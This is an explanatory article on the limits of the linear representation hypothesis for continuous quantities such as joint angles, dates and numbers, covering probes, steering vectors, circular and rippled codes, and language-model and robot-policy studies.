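# Limits of the linear representation hypothesis for continuous quantities and motor control

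## What "linear" can mean for a number, an angle or a path

The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about how artificial neural networks represent information. A network turns each input into long lists of numbers. According to the hypothesis, every concept has a direction in the space of those lists, and the further a list lies along that direction, the more of the concept is present. The idea developed around language models, and the concepts used to test it usually take two values, such as male or female, French or English, true or false. A machine that acts in the physical world also has to keep track of positions, speeds and forces, which vary continuously; angles, which return to their starting value after a full turn; and movements, which are series of positions. Whether the hypothesis holds for quantities like these depends a good deal on which version of it one means, because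 at least four different claims go by the name.

### Reading and changing a network's activations

Many robot arms that reach for objects, such as a mug, now run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that maps observations (camera images and an instruction in words) to actions (motor commands). In *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), the policy also receives the arm's joint readings, and it outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of motor commands produced at once.

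The network turns a camera image into a motor command through a stack of layers. At each layer, the current input produces a vector of numbers called the activation. This vector is a point in a space with one axis per number, often hundreds or thousands of axes, and the point moves as the arm moves.

Suppose an engineer records the activation at ten thousand moments, along with the true angle of the elbow. A linear probe is a linear map fitted to predict the angle from the activation. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. The usual score is R², the share of the angle's variance that the prediction accounts for. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the angle's variance. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average angle scores 0. Because the variance is in the denominator,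 the score depends on how widely the elbow moved during the recording as well as on the network.

Steering means changing a network's activations while it runs in order to change its output. Linear steering moves the activations along a straight line, usually by adding the same vector every time. If elbow angle were a direction in activation space, adding one vector would make the arm bend more and subtracting it would make the arm bend less.

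### Four claims under one name

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the name of the hypothesis to a 1976 cognitive science article, which used it for the idea that people encode numerical samples along an imaginary number line. By the survey's count, three papers used the phrase before 2022, and 612 had used it by December 2025. The modern meaning comes from work on word embeddings, which assign each word a vector. In 2013 researchers reported that the step from "king" to "queen" roughly equals the step from "man" to "woman". In 2022 Elhage and colleagues stated the general version, that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space.

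Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, identified three meanings of "linear representation" in use. In the subspace sense, the differences between paired words such as king and queen all lie along one line. In the measurement sense, a linear probe recovers the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts. They proved that if the output vectors of the word pairs differ along one direction, that direction works as a probe, and with a suitable inner product (the rule that defines lengths and angles in the space) it also yields the vector to add for the intervention.

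The proof covers two-valued concepts at the last layer of a language model, and Lee and colleagues warn against stretching it to the layers in between. For an elbow angle the restriction to two values matters more. Two points always lie on a straight line, so a pair of words leaves nothing that could bend. A quantity with hundreds of values can bend, double back or close into a loop. Applied to the elbow, the hypothesis then comes apart into these claims:

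1. A linear probe predicts the angle well from the activation.
2. The angle lies along one direction: as the elbow bends and nothing else changes, the activation moves in a straight line.
3. Several quantities combine by addition: the activation is a sum of one part for the elbow, one for the gripper, one for the mug's position, and so on.
4. Adding a vector to the activation changes the angle in the output, so that the arm bends differently.

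A linear probe can recover a quantity perfectly even when the activations for that quantity lie on a curve. Suppose a network stores the height x of a robot's hand, between 0 and 1 metre, as the pair (x, x²). A probe that reads only the first number has an R² of 1, yet the activations trace a parabola. The midpoint between the activations for heights 0 and 1 is (0.5, 0.5), which no height produces; a height of 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.25). *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore defines two properties separately, whether a reader of some fixed type can recover a quantity and what shape the average activation traces as only that quantity changes. A linear probe constrains that shape only in the few directions it uses.

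"Linear" can also mean that features add. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, reserve the term "linear representation" for an activation that is a sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, each multiplied by the feature's current value. They use "linear accessibility" for the existence of linear probes that return those values up to a small error. An activation can be such a sum even when linear probes cannot recover the values. If at most k out of m features are active at a time, a non-linear method can recover all the values from on the order of k·log(m/k) neurons, whereas linear probes need a number that grows roughly with k². The theorem is meant for language, where any one text touches few topics out of very many. An arm has few joints, but each of them has an angle at every moment, so sparsity does not help with the joints themselves.

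Garg and colleagues also prove that the vector that stores a feature and the vector that reads it can be almost at right angles to each other. For example, suppose a network stores hand height along (1, 0) and hand speed along (1, 1), and adds the two. A probe for height has to cancel out speed, so its weights are (1, −1), while the probe for speed has weights (0, 1). Both probes read their features perfectly. But if an engineer uses the height probe as a steering vector and adds (1, −1) to the activation, the height reading rises by 2 and the speed reading falls by 1. Adding (1, 0) instead changes height alone.

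*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives this as a reason to call the hypothesis a family of claims. A steering vector is a displacement from one activation to another, while a probe is a function that turns activations into numbers. Computers store both as lists of the same length, so they are easy to confuse, but they change differently when the units change. Suppose we double one coordinate of every activation and halve the weights that read it. At some points inside a transformer, the architecture behind most current models, this leaves the output unchanged. The steering vector's entry for that coordinate doubles while the probe's entry halves, so the angle between the two vectors changes even though the network computes the same function. A claim that a probe and a steering vector point the same way must therefore specify the scale used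 for each coordinate.

On the causal claim, Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a representation forms, which probes test, from whether later layers use it, which requires an intervention to test. An elbow angle may be perfectly readable at some layer yet play no part in the motor command. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) give the same warning about brains in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*. An experimenter's linear decoder may find a variable in some brain area, but there is no prior reason to think the brain relies on such a decoder.

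Even a vector that changes the output may do so unevenly. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered a chat model on 36 sets of questions about its behaviour. Steering worked more reliably for behaviours whose positive and negative examples separated well along the steering vector. Braun attributes the failures to a straight direction being a poor approximation of some behaviours. The evidence is a correlation across datasets, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out others.

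The strong version of the hypothesis is that networks represent all features as directions, and the weak version is that they represent some features this way. One good counterexample refutes the strong version, but Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute the weak one, since a defender can always reply that the counterexample was not one of the "some". They propose specifying the model, layer, feature and dataset for each claim, and whether the claim concerns formation or use.

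### Dimensions of a feature and dimensions of the space around it

One way to loosen the hypothesis is to let a feature have more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a d-dimensional feature as a function that maps each input in some set to a point in d-dimensional space. A pair of unrelated one-dimensional features would also meet that definition, so the paper adds the condition that the feature be irreducible. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two statistically independent parts, or makes it a mixture of two kinds of case that never occur together, one of them with fewer dimensions. The paper gives latitude and longitude as an example of a feature that might well split into independent parts.

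An angle θ that a network stores as (cos θ, sin θ) cannot be split into two independent features, at least if the joint visits all angles equally often. The two numbers depend on each other, since a cosine of 1 fixes the sine at 0, and rotating the axes does not remove this dependence because a circle is symmetric under rotation. Engels and colleagues, who found circles for days and months in language models, describe such features as linear in that they lie in a flat plane, but non-linear in that the plane has two dimensions.

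Chris Olah, replying to this work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), conceded that the 2022 definition had conflated two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He cares more about the second, by which he means that features combine by addition and that a feature's intensity corresponds to the length of its vector. A circle can satisfy both of these conditions if position around the circle gives the angle, distance from the centre gives the intensity, and the centre represents the absence of the feature.

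The circle is a simple manifold, which is a continuous set of points such as a curve or a surface. The representation manifold of a quantity is the manifold that activations trace as the quantity varies. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) defines the embedding dimension as the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains the manifold. A flat ring has intrinsic dimension 1, since a single angle locates each point, and embedding dimension 2. Twisting the ring out of its plane raises the embedding dimension to 3 or more but leaves the intrinsic dimension at 1.

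Jazayeri and Ostojic describe recordings from mouse neurons that track head direction, whose joint activity forms a ring that is far from flat, with an embedding dimension much larger than one. In noisy data, no small flat space contains every point, so researchers count the dimensions needed to capture a chosen share of the variance, often 80 percent. The reported embedding dimension therefore depends partly on the share they choose.

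### A joint angle on a circle

Suppose a network stores a joint angle θ as (cos θ, sin θ), with no noise. A linear probe for θ then has the form a + b·cos θ + c·sin θ. This sum is always a single cosine wave whose height and shift depend on the weights, an identity that *Evaluation of Circular Logistic Regression Models with Asymmetric Link Functions* (2026) spells out for regression on angles. If the joint visits every angle in its range equally often, the best probe is the wave closest to a straight line over that range.

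Over a full turn, from −π to π in radians, θ has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The ramp is antisymmetric around zero, so the constant and the cosine contribute nothing. The best weight on the sine is the average of θ·sin θ, which is 1, divided by the average of sin²θ, which is 1/2. The probe is therefore 2·sin θ, and its predictions have a variance of 2. That gives

R² = 2 ÷ (π²/3) = 6/π² ≈ 0.61.

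The probe makes large errors. It reads 57 degrees when the true angle is either 30 or 150 degrees, because the two angles have the same sine, and it reads zero when the true angle is 180 degrees.

Now let the joint move only between −45 and 45 degrees. The average of θ·sin θ becomes 0.1932, the average of sin²θ is 0.1817 and the variance of θ is 0.2056. The same recipe gives

R² = 0.1932² ÷ (0.1817 × 0.2056) ≈ 0.999.

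Any other quarter turn gives the same figure, since the probe can mix sine and cosine to suit. Intermediate ranges fall in between:

| Range of motion | R² of the best linear probe for θ | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.999 | 0.7° |
| 180° | 0.986 | 6° |
| 270° | 0.904 | 24° |
| 360° | 0.608 | 65° |

The code is the same circle in every row. Linear probes for the sine and cosine always score exactly 1, because those are the activation's coordinates, and an arctangent recovers θ from them without error. Statisticians predict angles this way, as *Adaptive estimation for nonparametric circular regression with errors in variables* (2025) explains. They also score errors by 1 − cos(θ₁ − θ₂), which correctly treats 179 and −179 degrees as close together. An R² of 0.61 for raw θ reflects a poor choice of target rather than a loss of information in the network.

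A language model trained on Othello games is a real example of this. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99 percent.

A high score over a full turn would not prove that the code is straight, either. If the network also stores cos 2θ and sin 2θ, the best R² for raw θ rises to 0.76, and with every multiple up to 10θ it reaches 0.94. The activations still form a closed loop with intrinsic dimension 1, but the loop now spans 20 dimensions. No finite number of these waves can reproduce the jump at 180 degrees, where the label changes to −180 while the arm hardly moves.

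Steering fails more easily than decoding. On the flat circle, moving the activation in a straight line from 0 degrees, at (1, 0), to 180 degrees, at (−1, 0), at first only shortens the vector, and the angle stays at 0 degrees. At the midpoint the activation reaches the centre, (0, 0), where no angle is encoded, and immediately after that the angle is 180 degrees. The real joint would have to pass through 90 degrees on the way, but the encoded angle never does.

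A fixed steering vector also fails, because its effect depends on the joint's current angle. Adding a small amount of (0, 1) increases the angle at 0 degrees, only lengthens the vector that encodes the angle at 90 degrees, and decreases the angle at 180 degrees.

Whole paths have the same problem in more dimensions. A ten-step action chunk for an arm with seven joints consists of 70 numbers. Even if 70 linear probes could decode each number accurately, a point between two good chunks may not be a good chunk. For example, if one path passes a mug on the left and another passes it on the right, their average runs into the mug.

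These failures disappear over a limited range of motion. Between −45 and 45 degrees, the vector (0, 1) increases the angle everywhere, though a small step at either end of the range turns it only 71 percent as far as the same step in the middle. An engineer who probed and steered the joint only within that range would find an R² of 0.999 and a steering vector that works, and might well conclude that the angle is represented as a direction. But the curve bulges away from the straight line between its ends by about a fifth of that line's length. The bulge doesn't affect the probe's R² because it lies along the cosine axis, where the probe puts no weight. Telling a line from an arc requires moving the joint further or measuring the shape directly.

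Many real joints cannot make a full turn. The wrist in *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* rolls from −172.8 to 172.8 degrees. In the part of the VLA that generates the commands, the activations for this angle form an open arc, with the two extremes far apart. If the VLA stored the angle on a true circle, the extremes would be very close together, and the best linear probe for the angle would reach an R² of 0.68. The activations curve even though the input to this part of the network represents the angle linearly, as a single number.

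## Theory: why a network might bend a continuous quantity

Theorists have given several reasons why a network might represent a quantity such as wrist angle along a curve, and others why it should use a straight line. Many of these reasons start from the same fact about how layers use each other's outputs.

### Arguments for a straight code

A typical layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Garg and colleagues quote an argument that Elhage and colleagues based on this structure in 2022. If a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out with one weighted sum, whereas a feature stored non-linearly takes more than one step to pick out.

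The argument from easy readout assumes that later layers need the value itself. Even if they do, a weighted sum can recover a value from a curved code, such as x from the pair (x, x²), so easy readout does not require the quantity to lie on a line. A quantity that later layers use but no linear probe can recover would be evidence against the argument.

A straight code does help with extrapolation. Suppose an engineer fits a linear probe to joint angles between −45 and 45 degrees. If the code is straight, the probe is still correct at 90 degrees. If the code is a circle, the probe reads 61 degrees when the joint is at 90, and 0 degrees when it is at 180. A later layer that learned its weights on the same narrow range would make the same errors. But a straight code loses this advantage if it bends just outside the training range, and training doesn't directly prevent that because those activations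 never occur during training.

A related argument concerns new combinations of familiar values. Suppose linear readouts trained on some combinations of concepts must classify every combination correctly, and retraining them on a different permitted set must leave the predicted probabilities unchanged. For concepts with two values each, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves that the activation must then be a sum of one part per concept, with the parts varying at right angles to each other. Such a code greatly reduces the training data needed. Ten two-valued concepts form 1,024 combinations, but under one of the training rules in the proof the readouts are trained on only 11 of them. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) shows that two combinations per concept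 value are enough if the activations already add up in this way.

Two values cannot form a curve, so the theorem constrains how concepts combine but not the shape of each one. For example, an activation can be the sum of a point on a circle for the elbow and a point on another circle, in a separate plane, for the wrist. Uselis and colleagues found only partial additivity in real image models, and models with more of it did better on unseen combinations. If a model without such additivity handled every new combination through linear readouts, that would show that the theorem's conditions do not describe real training.

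Training does not always produce shared directions even for two-valued concepts. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, analysed a network that sees objects with a shape and a colour. They measured the step from circle to square once among red objects and once among blue ones. If shape has a single direction, the cosine of the angle between the two steps is 1. In a network without non-linear functions, the cosine at the end of training is

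(1 − √(ab)) ÷ (1 + √(ab)),

where a is the variance due to the interaction of shape and colour in the inputs, divided by the variance due to shape alone, and b is the same ratio in the training targets. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.02, the inputs have a cosine of 0.33, the targets 0.96 and the trained network 0.82. The result is 1 only if the inputs or the targets contain no interaction, and the two non-linear functions that they studied weaken the alignment further. Parallel steps in a network whose inputs and targets both had strong interactions would contradict the formula. It does not address whether a joint angle bends, since an angle can follow the same curve in every context.

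### One dimension is too few and one per value too many

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, argue for curves on grounds of capacity. They were studying how a language model counts the characters in a line of text, up to 150. Suppose a network has to store 150 values in activations no longer than 1, a limit much like the one that a transformer's normalisation steps impose. These are the distances between neighbouring values under four codes:

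| Code | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Circle plus waves that go around two and three times | 6 | 0.090 |
| One dimension per value | 150 | 1.41 |

On a straight line, a little noise is enough to confuse neighbouring values. Giving each value its own dimension solves this but uses 150 dimensions, and it puts 42 as far from 43 as from 150. The six-dimensional curve winds, so it fits more length into the same space and leaves more distance between neighbouring values.

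A network might also bend a quantity to make its values easier to compare. Transformers compare vectors by taking their dot product, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. If each value is a single number, the dot product is the ordinary product, which grows steadily and has no peak where the values match. If two values θ and φ lie on a circle, the dot product is cos(θ − φ), which peaks when they are equal. Rotating one of the circles moves the peak to any chosen difference, so a network can detect, for example, that one count is slightly below another.

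Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) point out in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that a bent code also lets the next layer compute more in one step. Weighted sums of the coordinates (1, z, z²) include every quadratic function of z, whereas a straight code yields only straight-line functions. The argument for straight codes assumes that layers read through weighted sums, but that assumption favours bent codes when later layers need more than the value itself.

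The capacity argument assumes that dimensions are scarce and that the network has to distinguish neighbouring values. A crowded network that stored a quantity finely and used it, yet kept it on a line, would be evidence against the argument. Coarser quantities should need fewer dimensions, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the count of characters remaining, which covers a smaller range, occupies a smaller subspace than the count of characters so far.

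### From a similarity matrix to a ripple

The compromise between one dimension and 150 follows from a short calculation. Suppose a joint that turns all the way around has eight positions, 45 degrees apart, and each position should have a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with the rest. These dot products depend only on the separation between positions, so they form an 8 × 8 circulant matrix, in which the rows are shifted copies of one another.

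An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix merely rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Consider the list of cos kθ at the eight positions, for some whole number k. The matrix replaces each entry with itself plus half of each neighbour:

cos kθ + ½ cos k(θ − 45°) + ½ cos k(θ + 45°) = (1 + cos 45k°) · cos kθ.

The cosine wave is thus an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 + cos 45k°, and so is the sine wave. The constant list (k = 0) has eigenvalue 2. The two waves that go around once have eigenvalue 1.71, the two that go around twice have 1, the two that go around three times have 0.29, and the one that goes around four times has 0.

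To build vectors with exactly the desired dot products, one gives each eigenvector its own axis and scales it by the square root of its eigenvalue. That takes seven dimensions here. With less room, keeping the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues gives the smallest total squared error in the matrix. Keeping five of them turns the joint angle θ into

(0.50, 0.65 cos θ, 0.65 sin θ, 0.50 cos 2θ, 0.50 sin 2θ).

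The first three coordinates describe a flat circle. The last two go around twice for every turn of the joint, so the curve rises and falls as it goes around. This is the ripple, and it leaves a trace in the similarities:

| Separation | Desired similarity | Three eigenvectors | Five eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 45° | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 135° | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
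| 180° | 0 | −0.18 | 0.07 |

With five eigenvectors, the similarity falls below zero and then rises again, a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They obtained the same effect with 150 points reduced to five dimensions. If the desired similarity is narrower, the eigenvalues decrease more slowly and a good approximation needs more dimensions.

The calculation assumes a preference for local similarity and a particular measure of error, which training may not minimise. Gurnee and colleagues therefore simulated a physical model without eigenvectors. They placed 100 points, ordered in a ring, on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve whose similarities show two rings. A narrower zone of attraction bends the curve more, and in three dimensions the curve resembles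 the seam of a baseball.

So packing many points into a small space is enough to produce ripples, although the simulation cannot show that packing causes them in a trained network. On the curve of sines and cosines, a single matrix can move every point to the next, and the comparison of two counts relies on this, but a curve from the simulation generally has no such matrix. If similarities fell to zero and stayed there in a code confined to a few dimensions, that would be evidence against both versions.

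### Distance along the curve

On a rippled curve, straight-line distance is a poor measure of how far apart two values are. If we scale the five-dimensional vectors to length 1, joint positions 90 degrees apart are 1.41 apart in activation space, while opposite positions are only 1.36 apart. Modell and colleagues worked out when distance along the curve is a better measure.

They define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between any two of them. The distance between two years could be the number of years separating them, and the distance between two hues could be the arc between them on the colour wheel. As in Olah's version of the circle, a vector's length gives the feature's intensity and its direction gives the value. Their continuous correspondence hypothesis is that each value has its own direction, which changes continuously with the value. A range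 of values with two ends therefore produces an unbroken curve that never crosses itself, and a circular range produces a closed loop.

A second hypothesis is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the two directions depends only on the distance d between the values and is approximately 1 − c·d² for some positive constant c. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, or about 2c·d² here, so a small step of size d in the feature is a step of about √(2c)·d in activation space. Any path along the curve is made up of such small steps, so it is √(2c) times as long as the corresponding path through the values. This factor is 1 for a flat circle and 1.24 for the five-dimensional curve, where the distance along the curve is 1.9 between positions 90 degrees apart and 3.9 between opposite positions.

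Modell and colleagues tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, an early language model. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order, as the first hypothesis requires. But distances along the curve were not proportional to differences in years, because recent years were further apart. When the researchers instead compared distances along the curve with differences in log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, the correlation rose to 0.99.

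That fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because they changed the distance after the first one failed, and some relabelling of the values will always even out the spacing along an open curve. The second hypothesis can be refuted only if the experimenter fixes the distance beforehand. The first is easier to refute, either by a jump in direction between neighbouring values or by two distinct values with the same direction. Neither hypothesis explains why a network would represent a quantity with a curve rather than a line. Directions are points on a sphere, which contains no straight lines, so in this framework even a straight code appears as an arc unless it runs through the origin.

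### Shapes inherited from the training data

The capacity argument had to assume a preference for representations whose similarity falls with distance. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this preference to the training text. Its theory covers word embeddings trained only on how often pairs of words occur near each other. Such embeddings approximate the leading eigenvectors of a matrix of normalised co-occurrence counts. If the count for two months depends only on the interval between them, the matrix is circulant, and the derivation for the eight joint positions applies unchanged. The months' coordinates are then sines and cosines, and the slowest waves have the largest amplitude. Years have a first and a last, so they form an open rippled curve instead of a loop.

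The same theory explains both why the code is curved and why linear probes succeed on it. A probe on the first r components approximates a straight ramp by adding up waves. For a quantity such as the year, the bound on the probe's squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r.

One test of the theory is to remove the co-occurrence statistics and see whether the shape disappears. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia counts, and the circle of months remained. They argue that the embeddings recover the order of the months from the many other words that vary with the season, such as "ski" and "beach". This explanation is plausible, and they show that a handful of strongly seasonal words is enough to recover the order. But it makes the theory harder to refute, because an experimenter would have to remove the seasonal pattern from the whole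 vocabulary.

The symmetry is easier to check. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) found in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* that the interval between two months accounts for 87 percent of the variance in their normalised co-occurrences. They also extended the theory to other symmetries. For directions in the sky, the sines and cosines become spherical harmonics, the equivalent waves on a sphere. The activations for stars and other celestial objects followed this pattern in five of the seven language models they examined.

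Whether a network inherits a shape also depends on its capacity. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders, which compress their input into a small number of dimensions and then reconstruct it, on 12 artificial features correlated in a ring. With fewer than six dimensions, a non-linear autoencoder arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten it put them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension. In autoencoders trained on real text, the circle of months likewise disappeared as capacity grew. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already described a similar pattern, in which a model puts correlated features at right angles if it can, close together if it cannot, and collapses them into one direction if dimensions are very scarce.

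Networks can also form these shapes without correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on two tasks in which no pair of inputs appeared more than once, so the inputs were uncorrelated. One task was addition that wraps around, as on a clock, and the other was judging the compass direction from one US city to another. The first network formed circles and the second a map. Keeping only the directions that encode the cities' coordinates lowered accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing only those directions lowered it to 22 percent. These shapes exist because the task requires the values, which counts against a purely statistical account. To tell whether a shape comes from the task or from correlations, Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the features that form it also occur together in the data.

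The statistical account would need adjusting for a robot arm. Joint limits and usual postures make an arm visit some angles far more often than others, so the leading eigenvectors might not be pure waves. Karkada and colleagues suggest only that a network trained to predict an animal's next position from its past paths would form similar codes.

### Neurons with preferred values

Many brain areas use a population code, in which neurons jointly represent a quantity and each neuron responds most to its own preferred value. A neuron's tuning curve plots its response against the quantity's value. In *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, De and Chaudhuri (2023) calculated the shape that such a population's activity traces as the value changes.

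Suppose the tuning curves are identical bell curves with centres spaced evenly around a circular quantity. The covariance of two neurons then depends only on the distance between their preferred values, so the covariance matrix is circulant. If each bell has a standard deviation of σ, as a fraction of the full range, the eigenvalue for a wave with p cycles around the circle is proportional to exp(−4π²σ²p²). The linear subspace that holds 95 percent of the variance then has about 0.44/σ dimensions. That is 6 dimensions for σ = 0.075 and 44 for σ = 0.01, even though a single coordinate locates each point.

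The number of dimensions grows very quickly with the number of quantities encoded. De and Chaudhuri obtain more than 600,000 dimensions for broad bell-shaped tuning to eight variables at once. Principal component analysis, the standard method of fitting a flat space to data, would not reveal that only eight variables underlie such recordings. A linear decoder may still work well, because a weighted sum of many narrow responses can approximate almost any function of the value, including the value itself. But linear analysis misses the shape of the code and the number of variables behind it.

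The growth depends on each neuron responding to a combination of all the variables. For an arm with seven joints and σ = 0.1, seven separate populations, one for each joint, need about 5 dimensions each, or 35 in all. If every neuron is tuned to all seven angles together, the same formula gives on the order of 100,000 dimensions. With the additive codes of Uselis and colleagues, the arm would need close to 35.

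De and Chaudhuri assume that the neurons share a tuning shape and that their preferred values cover the whole range. They leave out noise, which would only add dimensions. Population activity can still fit into a few dimensions if tuning is so broad that each neuron responds to nearly every value. If every response is a single cosine wave, for instance, the population traces a flat circle. If recordings from a brain area fitted into a few flat dimensions while an animal varied several quantities, that would suggest the area does not use narrow, combined tuning. The animal would have to cover the full range of each quantity, however, because even a strongly curved code looks flat over a short range.

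## Decoding numbers, dates and places from language models

Language models are convenient for studying straight and curved codes because researchers can compare the known value of a date, place or number with the activations its name produces. Most studies have done this with linear probes. They find that much of this information can be read from the activations, but reach different conclusions about how it is encoded.

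### Maps and timelines

Much of the later work builds on a study by Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They collected six sets of names: places in the world, the United States and New York City, historical figures, works of entertainment, and newspaper headlines. They ran each name through Llama 2, a family of language models, and recorded the activation at its last token, the word or piece of a word that the model processes as one unit. They then fitted linear probes for location or date and scored them on names left out of the fit. For comparison they also fitted non-linear probes, small networks with 256 neurons. These are the R² scores for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters:

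| Names | Quantity | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Latitude and longitude | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | Latitude and longitude | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | Latitude and longitude | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | Year of death | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | Release date | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | Publication date | 0.746 | 0.739 |

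The non-linear probes performed hardly better than the linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly, "or at the very least" that they are linearly decodable. The result supports only the second claim. If a model represented a quantity x as a point (x, x²) on a parabola, a linear probe could read x from the first coordinate, so a non-linear probe would have no advantage even though the representation is curved.

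They also raised an objection to their own result. The model might store only which country a place is in, and the probe might learn the map by assigning each country its central coordinates. If places were spread evenly over all longitudes and the model stored only which of n equally wide countries each one was in, such a probe would leave 1/n² of the variance in longitude unexplained. Four countries would therefore be enough for an R² of 0.94.

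To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. When they left out a New York borough, it rose from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to chance. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong position. They called this weak evidence for a real map, since a hierarchy of regions that doesn't follow national borders could produce the same pattern.

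### Three accounts of numerical magnitude

Release dates cover 70 years, whereas the numbers in ordinary text range over many powers of ten. Researchers have proposed three codes for their size. On a linear scale, equal differences are equally far apart. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios are. In a digit-wise code, each decimal digit has its own circle, on which 9 is next to 0. The codes predict different distances between the activations for two numbers. In the table, the digit circles all have radius 1, and only the comparisons within a column matter:

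| Pair | Linear scale | Logarithmic scale | Digit circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 | 100 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 800 and 900 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 800 and 850 | 50 | 0.06 | 2.00 |
| 799 and 800 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.07 |

The first two rows distinguish the linear scale from the logarithmic one. The last three distinguish both scales from digit circles, on which 800 is closer to 900 than to 799, and furthest from 850. An experimenter therefore has to compare distances between numbers, including pairs like these.

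The best-known case for the linear account is *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* by Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024). They gave two Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, and their probes reached a high R² at every layer. But they fitted every probe to the base-2 logarithm of the number to keep the regression stable. Their results therefore show a linear readout of the logarithm and do not support equal spacing of the numbers themselves.

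The probes' high R² also hides large errors, because the numbers span an enormous range. At every layer, the probes placed fewer than half of the numbers within 1 percent of the true value. If numbers are spread evenly within each digit length, a probe whose predictions are based only on the number of digits scores an R² of 0.99, although it is typically wrong by a factor of 1.8. Even an R² of 0.9999 corresponds to a typical error of 6 percent. In the first layer of Llama 2, the probe's predictions did form flat bands, one for each digit length. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) also reports probes for the base-2 logarithm. These probes reached an R² above 0.998 on synthetic data that mixed decimal and scientific notation, but only 0.51 in a harder setting.

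*Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) measured how language models space numbers. It projected activations for numbers near successive powers of ten onto one line and fitted β, the ratio of the distance covered by each tenfold step to that of the step before. A β of 1 means logarithmic spacing, 10 means linear spacing, and anything below 1 means stronger compression than logarithmic. With a line chosen by principal component analysis, which doesn't use the numbers' values, β ranged across five models from 0.54 in Pythia to 1.33 in a small Llama 3.2 model. In a sixth model, Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers were barely in order.

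For Mistral-7B, β was 1.05 with principal component analysis but 14.87 with partial least squares, which finds the direction that varies most closely with the numbers. A supervised method can therefore shift the spacing towards whatever labels the experimenter supplies.

In a control experiment, AlQuabeh and colleagues replaced the numbers with random letter strings of the same length. The strings accounted for less of the variance along the line, but in Pythia they were ordered by length almost as well as the numbers were by size, with nearly the same β (0.53 against 0.54). Some of the apparent encoding of magnitude could therefore be an encoding of text length.

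In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) compared all pairwise distances instead of projecting onto a line, and preregistered the hypotheses and analysis. The test used 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in five carrier sentences. At the best layers of Llama 3 8B, differences in the logarithm accounted for 83 to 88 percent of the variance in distance, and differences in the number itself for 14 to 32 percent. The logarithmic model fit the distances better than the linear one at all 16 layers examined, in both Llama and Mistral. Zhu and colleagues' probes also predicted logarithms, so there was little conflict between the two studies, although Cacioli presents the result as resolving one.

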